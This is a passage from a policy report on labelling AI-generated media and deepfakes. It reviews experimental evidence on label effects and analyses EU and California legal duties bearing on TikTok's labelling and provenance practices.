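In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested correct labels on misleading AI images that had circulated on social media. They showed the images to 7,579 Americans, and every label reduced belief in the images' claims. In the first of two experiments, "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect, and "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. The "AI-Generated" label barely changed whether people said they would share or like the post.

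Those participants saw a single post with a prominent label, whereas TikTok users scroll past many posts. Ide and colleagues interviewed 28 people, 13 of them blind or with low vision, and found that they often overlooked platforms' labels and relied more on titles and comments. Labels may therefore have weaker effects in real use than in experiments.

People who notice labels tend to treat them as a sign of whether a claim is true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,354 people in the EU and the US, using true and false claims illustrated with AI-generated or human-made images. Labels made participants less likely to believe claims with labelled AI images, whether the claims were true or false, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Overall, participants became slightly worse at telling true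 claims from false ones.

Platforms miss so many deepfakes that it matters whether labelling some posts makes the unlabelled ones more credible. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 German Instagram users six authentic and six AI images. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images had a label. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered an image's perceived authenticity by about 0.09, while seeing labels on other posts raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by about 0.02. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 participants, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

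There is weaker evidence that unlabelled fakes gain trust when other images are labelled. Pawelczyk and colleagues found a statistically significant gain for unlabelled authentic photographs (0.024), where more trust is welcome, but not for unlabelled AI images (0.011). Their experiment was too small to settle whether AI images gain trust too. Even if unlabelled fakes gained the full 0.02, labels would still reduce average belief in fakes as long as they covered more than about 17% of them. Rijsbosch and colleagues found 33% coverage, so on these figures partial labelling is better than none. This assumes that people react to TikTok videos as they do to images in a survey, and that the gain for unlabelled posts doesn't depend on how many others have labels.

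A video can still influence people who know it is fake. In one of Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, 86% of participants who saw a deepfake of the official's confession without a warning judged him guilty because of it. A specific warning beforehand reduced this to 47%. In a control group that saw a version with the incriminating words drowned out, only 10% judged him guilty because of the video. In an earlier experiment, 54% of those who were warned and believed that the video was fake still relied on it to find the official guilty.

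The official was fictional, so some participants may have treated the confession as part of a story. The experiments therefore probably overstate the problem for real people whom viewers know from other sources. However, the warning was blunter than TikTok's label. Participants were told before the video that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake", whereas viewers cannot tell from "Contains AI-generated media" that the event never happened.

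Labels are even less effective against content that persuades by argument. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) found in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* that nearly 95% of participants believed the labels on written policy messages, but the messages changed their attitudes just as much with an AI label as without one. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it, whereas fabricated footage is worthless as evidence once people know it is fabricated.

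Damage to a person's reputation may be harder to undo than a false belief. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* described research in which fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The negative feelings had largely faded by the end of the week, though participants in an experiment do not keep seeing the same clip in their feeds.

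## What EU and US authorities ask of TikTok

The EU requires TikTok to reduce the risks created by deepfakes that its users post, but largely lets the company decide how. California's rules are narrower but stricter. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must read, display and preserve the provenance data in the files they receive. Neither EU law nor California law requires TikTok to find and label every deepfake. Most of the other rules and promises either bind other parties or carry no penalty.

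| Instrument | Who must act | What they must do | From | Does it bind TikTok? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Very large platforms | Assess and reduce systemic risks; marking deepfakes is one option | August 2023 | Yes, but not to any particular label |
| EU election guidelines | Very large platforms | Label deepfakes clearly and keep the labels when users re-share posts | 2024 | No, they are recommendations |
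| EU Code of Conduct on Disinformation | Companies that sign it | Warn users about manipulative AI content and look for it proactively | 2025 | By its own signature |
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Makers of generative AI tools | Put machine-readable marks in the output and make it detectable | 2 August 2026 (older tools: 2 December 2026) | Only for its own AI tools |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Professional users of AI who make deepfakes | Disclose them visibly | 2 August 2026 | Only for deepfakes it makes itself |
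| 2024 election accord | Companies that sign it | Work against deceptive AI content in elections | February 2024 | No, it is voluntary |
| California AI Transparency Act | Makers of generative AI tools | Mark AI output and offer a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 | Only for its own AI tools |
| The same Act, as amended by AB 853 | Platforms with over 2 million monthly users | Read, display and preserve provenance data | 1 January 2027 | Yes |

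### The Digital Services Act

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok has 135.9 million, according to the European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, which covers the very large platforms and search engines that the Commission supervises. Article 34 requires TikTok to assess the risks its service poses to elections, public health, fundamental rights and other public interests, and Article 35 requires it to reduce those risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective means.

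One option, described in Article 35(1)(k), is for a platform to make deepfakes "distinguishable through prominent markings" and give users an easy way to declare them. The clause doesn't mention AI, so it also covers a realistic fake made in Photoshop, or video-game footage passed off as a real battle. TikTok's "Contains AI-generated media" label would be inaccurate for both.

Since marking is only an option, a missing label does not in itself break the law. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that neither the DSA nor its public guidance specifies what a label should look like, how a platform should detect deepfakes, or what it should do about false labels. They found that only a third of deepfakes carried a label, which could support an argument that platforms' measures are ineffective, but there is no official minimum to compare that share with.

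The election guidelines and the disinformation code make the expectation more specific. TikTok already follows part of the guidelines by writing its AI labels into downloaded files. The code is voluntary, but it is a benchmark for how well a platform handles disinformation, so breaking a commitment under it could count against TikTok in a DSA case.

Regulators may have a stronger case against TikTok for not enforcing its labelling rule for creators than for failing to add labels itself. Rijsbosch and colleagues read Article 14 of the DSA as requiring platforms to enforce their terms and conditions, including any labelling rules for users, and Stanusch and colleagues concluded that TikTok does nothing to enforce its rule. The case would be hard to make from public records, however. Platforms must report moderation decisions to an EU database, but the database has no filter for labelling decisions,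 and TikTok does not seem to use the "synthetic media" tag.

### Commission action against TikTok

The Commission's clearest action on AI content was a request for information on 14 March 2024. ClickOnDetroit's *Europe asks Google, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms* (2024) reported that the Commission sent questionnaires to eight platforms and search engines about how they were curbing the risks of generative AI, such as the viral spread of deepfakes. Such a request gathers evidence and does not accuse the platform of a breach.

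Later action has mostly concerned issues other than AI labels. In *Commission sends additional request for information to TikTok* (2024), the European Commission asked about information manipulation during the Romanian elections that November. On 17 December 2024, it opened proceedings over TikTok's handling of election risks, especially those linked to its recommender system and political advertising. The proceedings are not about labels, though AI content can be part of a manipulation campaign. The most recent finding, in the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, concerns "rabbit holes" of videos about subjects such as sadness and body image.

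By 6 November 2026, the Commission had issued five sets of preliminary findings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act (DSA) and accepted commitments from it twice, but had not fined it. It had fined X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million under the same law, so TikTok has good reason to take a DSA case seriously, though less reason to expect one about AI labels.

### Who must disclose a deepfake under the AI Act

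The AI Act deals with an earlier stage, when someone makes the content. It defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered picture, video or sound recording that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and that someone could wrongly take for authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets this definition broadly in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

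The Commission takes "existing" in the definition of a deepfake to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented person in an invented street can be a deepfake. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower or mice arguing about cheese would not count. The maker's intentions are irrelevant. If children or people with little digital experience will probably see the content, it may count as a deepfake even if it would mislead only them, which makes the threshold low on TikTok. The rules are lighter for satire and fiction, whose makers must still disclose a deepfake but can do so without spoiling the work.

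Suppose an AI video shows a beach in front of a real hotel that overlooks a car park. A guest posts it as a joke, and the hotel posts the same file to attract bookings. The video is a deepfake in both cases because it shows a real place in a way viewers could take for authentic. The company that provides the AI tool must put a machine-readable mark in the file, whoever posts it.

The guest has no duty to disclose anything under the AI Act, which exempts people who use AI for a "purely personal, non-professional activity". The guidelines give the example of deepfakes that individuals share on social media. But anyone who regularly earns money from such posts loses the exemption, so it may not cover many of the accounts that publish AI videos in bulk.

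The hotel must tell viewers that the video is AI-made, at the latest when they first see it. It can use TikTok's creator label, since the guidelines allow businesses to rely on a platform's labelling tool if the disclosure is clear. It probably couldn't rely on "#ai" at the end of a long caption. TikTok accepts disclosure in the description, but the guidelines rule out information that people can easily overlook. If the hotel doesn't disclose, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for a small or medium-sized business).

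TikTok has no duty to label either post under the AI Act, because it only hosts them. The guidelines "strongly" encourage platforms to preserve other companies' marks and help people detect AI content, but state that hosts are not liable under the Act. TikTok's own rules still require both the guest and the hotel to label the video, and the DSA's duty to reduce risks covers both posts. Because the personal exemption leaves a large gap that only the platform can fill, Rijsbosch and colleagues think labelling by platforms will probably remain essential.

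When TikTok provides its own AI tools, the Act requires it to mark their output and make it detectable as AI-generated. TikTok must also disclose any deepfake it publishes in its own marketing.

### The end of the grace period

Providers of AI tools that were on the EU market before 2 August 2026 had four extra months to start marking their output. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reported on 2 December that this period had ended. The extension never applied to the duty to visibly disclose deepfakes, which professional users have had since August. Deepfakes made before 2 August need no label, although the Commission encourages people to add one.

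More of the files that reach TikTok should now carry a mark it could read. Luma's two files in the September upload test, for example, had no machine-readable signal. If Luma's tool was already on the EU market in August, that was permissible in September but is not now. But the marks may not all be in a form that TikTok recognises. *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that the EU was still working on common technical standards for marking and detection. It also reported that Poland's AI enforcement body, the first national one in the EU to be fully set up, had started work only on 28 October.

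### Promises to Washington

In the United States, TikTok's early commitments on AI labels were voluntary. In February 2024 it became a founding signatory of the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, in which technology companies promised to work on provenance, detection and public education. The accord set no penalties for companies that did not keep these promises.

On 14 May 2024 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, sent TikTok nine questions about its work on AI content and elections. TikTok (2024) replied ten days later with informative answers about its policies, education campaigns and new use of Content Credentials, but very little about detection.

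Warner asked what kinds of classifiers TikTok was developing to identify AI content and how far they depended on help from AI companies. TikTok answered that it "continues to develop and test models" and was working with other C2PA members on metadata. It did not describe the models, give their accuracy, or say whether AI companies contributed to them. When Warner asked about detection tools for the public, TikTok pointed to C2PA's Verify tool and its own plan to attach credentials, neither of which would help detect an unmarked deepfake from another company's generator.

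Two other answers were incomplete. Warner asked for the engagement rate of TikTok's public education work, but TikTok only listed its campaigns. He also asked whether it would commit to a common database of content that breaks platforms' rules. TikTok said it would welcome "additional initiatives" and cited its work with StopNCII, which lets platforms match and remove intimate images shared without consent, but did not commit to the database. Some vagueness about detection is defensible because details could help people evade it, but an overall error rate would reveal much less and would have let Warner judge whether the system worked.

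### California's duties for platforms

California's AI Transparency Act originally applied to companies that make generative AI tools. In October 2025 the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) extended it to large online platforms, defined as those with more than 2 million monthly users. TikTok, which told Warner that it had 170 million users in the US, is far above that threshold. The bill also delayed the original Act's start from January to 2 August 2026, to align it with the EU's AI Act.

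From 1 January 2027, a large platform must check whether the content it distributes contains provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard. The C2PA standard would presumably qualify. If the data reliably show that an AI system made or substantially altered the content, or that a camera captured it, the platform must tell users that the data exist, name the system or device, and say whether a digital signature is available. It must also let users inspect the data and, "to the extent technically feasible", must not knowingly strip the data or signatures.

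TikTok's practice in September 2026 fell short of this in several ways. It failed to label OpenAI's files even though their credentials were valid. Its standard label does not name the generator. It also removed most of the original provenance signals from uploaded files. TikTok would have a weak case for arguing that it cannot feasibly preserve them when it re-encodes a video, because it already writes its own manifests and could list the original as the parent.

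The duty to identify camera recordings goes further than TikTok's AI labels, and it could help people trust genuine footage. But AB 853 covers only data that is still in the file, so if someone strips the manifest before uploading a deepfake, the law does not require TikTok to recognise it by other means.

Each violation carries a civil penalty of $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation. A single continuing violation would cost about $1.8 million a year, which is little for a company of TikTok's size. The total would be much larger if a court counted each mishandled post as a violation, which the text does not rule out. Only the state's Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue for the penalty.

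AB 853 set out these duties in 2025. A further law, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), SB 1000 rewrote the Act's detection and provenance obligations and extended the Act to makers of publicly accessible AI tools of any size. Having few users therefore no longer exempts TikTok's own AI tools.

### Federal law and the joint venture

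Federal law on AI content has concentrated on removing intimate images published without consent. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove such images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request, and labelling them is not enough to comply. The COPIED Act, a Senate bill, is closer to California's approach because it would restrict the removal of provenance information. In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues named California, rather than the United States as a whole, among their examples of jurisdictions with marking and disclosure laws.

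The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws. A proposed moratorium on them failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and California later passed SB 1000. However, a lawsuit or an act of Congress could still block the platform duties. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) described a "growing tension" in U.S. AI governance.

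Since January 2026, a joint venture with majority American ownership has controlled content moderation for TikTok's US users, while TikTok's global business has kept other functions, including advertising. This arrangement changes nothing in the EU, where the Commission's register lists the Irish company TikTok Technology Limited as the provider. It is less clear which company is responsible for complying with California's AB 853, which defines a large online platform by its function and number of users and does not specify who is responsible when several companies share the work. The joint venture is the obvious candidate because it controls moderation, but the global business could share responsibility if it runs the software that reads and strips credentials.

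### The dispute over mandatory labelling

Supporters of mandatory rules can point out that, under voluntary ones, about half of the AI posts in the 2025 studies had no disclosure, and automatic labels have not closed the gap. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) argued that fakes used to be relatively easy to detect, but generative AI has made convincing ones much cheaper and easier to produce. An analysis from the California Legislature (2025) predicted that the state's rules would allow "large-scale classification of content as either authentic or artificial". This is too optimistic because content without provenance data would remain unclassified.

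Opponents argue that mandatory labels can restrict or compel speech, and they have won in court in the US. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down AB 2655, a California law that required large platforms to remove or label certain deceptive election content. The judge ruled that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts. The same judge struck down a companion law, AB 2839, on free-speech grounds. AB 853 should be easier to defend because it requires platforms to pass on information already in a file, not to judge whether a post is deceptive. It could still face a similar challenge.

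The objections about cost and unreliable detection seem persuasive against a general duty to detect deepfakes, but not against California's narrower duty to read and preserve signed data. If the law required TikTok to label every deepfake, TikTok would have to rely on detection models for unmarked files, and it has not published how often those models mislabel authentic posts. Heavy fines for missed deepfakes would also encourage it to label too much. California's duty carries far less of this risk. TikTok already has software that reads manifests, so the extra cost should be modest for a platform of its size.

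### Whether legal pressure changed TikTok's labels

Some of the legal pressure on TikTok came early enough that it could have prompted the company's changes, but some came too late. TikTok introduced the creator label in September 2023, within weeks of the DSA's risk duties taking effect, and the label is the kind of user function that Article 35(1)(k) describes. But TikTok had already required disclosure since early that year and had committed to the Partnership on AI's code in February. It began reading Content Credentials on 9 May 2024, eight weeks after the Commission's questionnaire. Warner's letter came five days after that launch, so the letter cannot have prompted it.

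The public checker that TikTok released in November 2026 is the best evidence that the law had an effect. It came out 13 days before the EU grace period ended, and both the AI Act and California's Act require makers of AI tools to offer a way to detect the tools' output. The checker recognises only content from TikTok's own AI features, which is all those laws require it to cover. If TikTok had been acting purely to help the public identify deepfakes, it would have had good reason to include the outside content it already labels.

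Even this evidence is circumstantial. TikTok has not said that it made these changes to comply with the law, and it had other reasons to, such as pressure from advertisers and competition with platforms adopting the same standard. It also introduced its main labelling features worldwide, so researchers cannot compare countries with and without a legal duty. California's deadline offers a better test. If TikTok starts naming generators and preserving their credentials around 1 January 2027, and does so only for American users, the law will be the most likely explanation.
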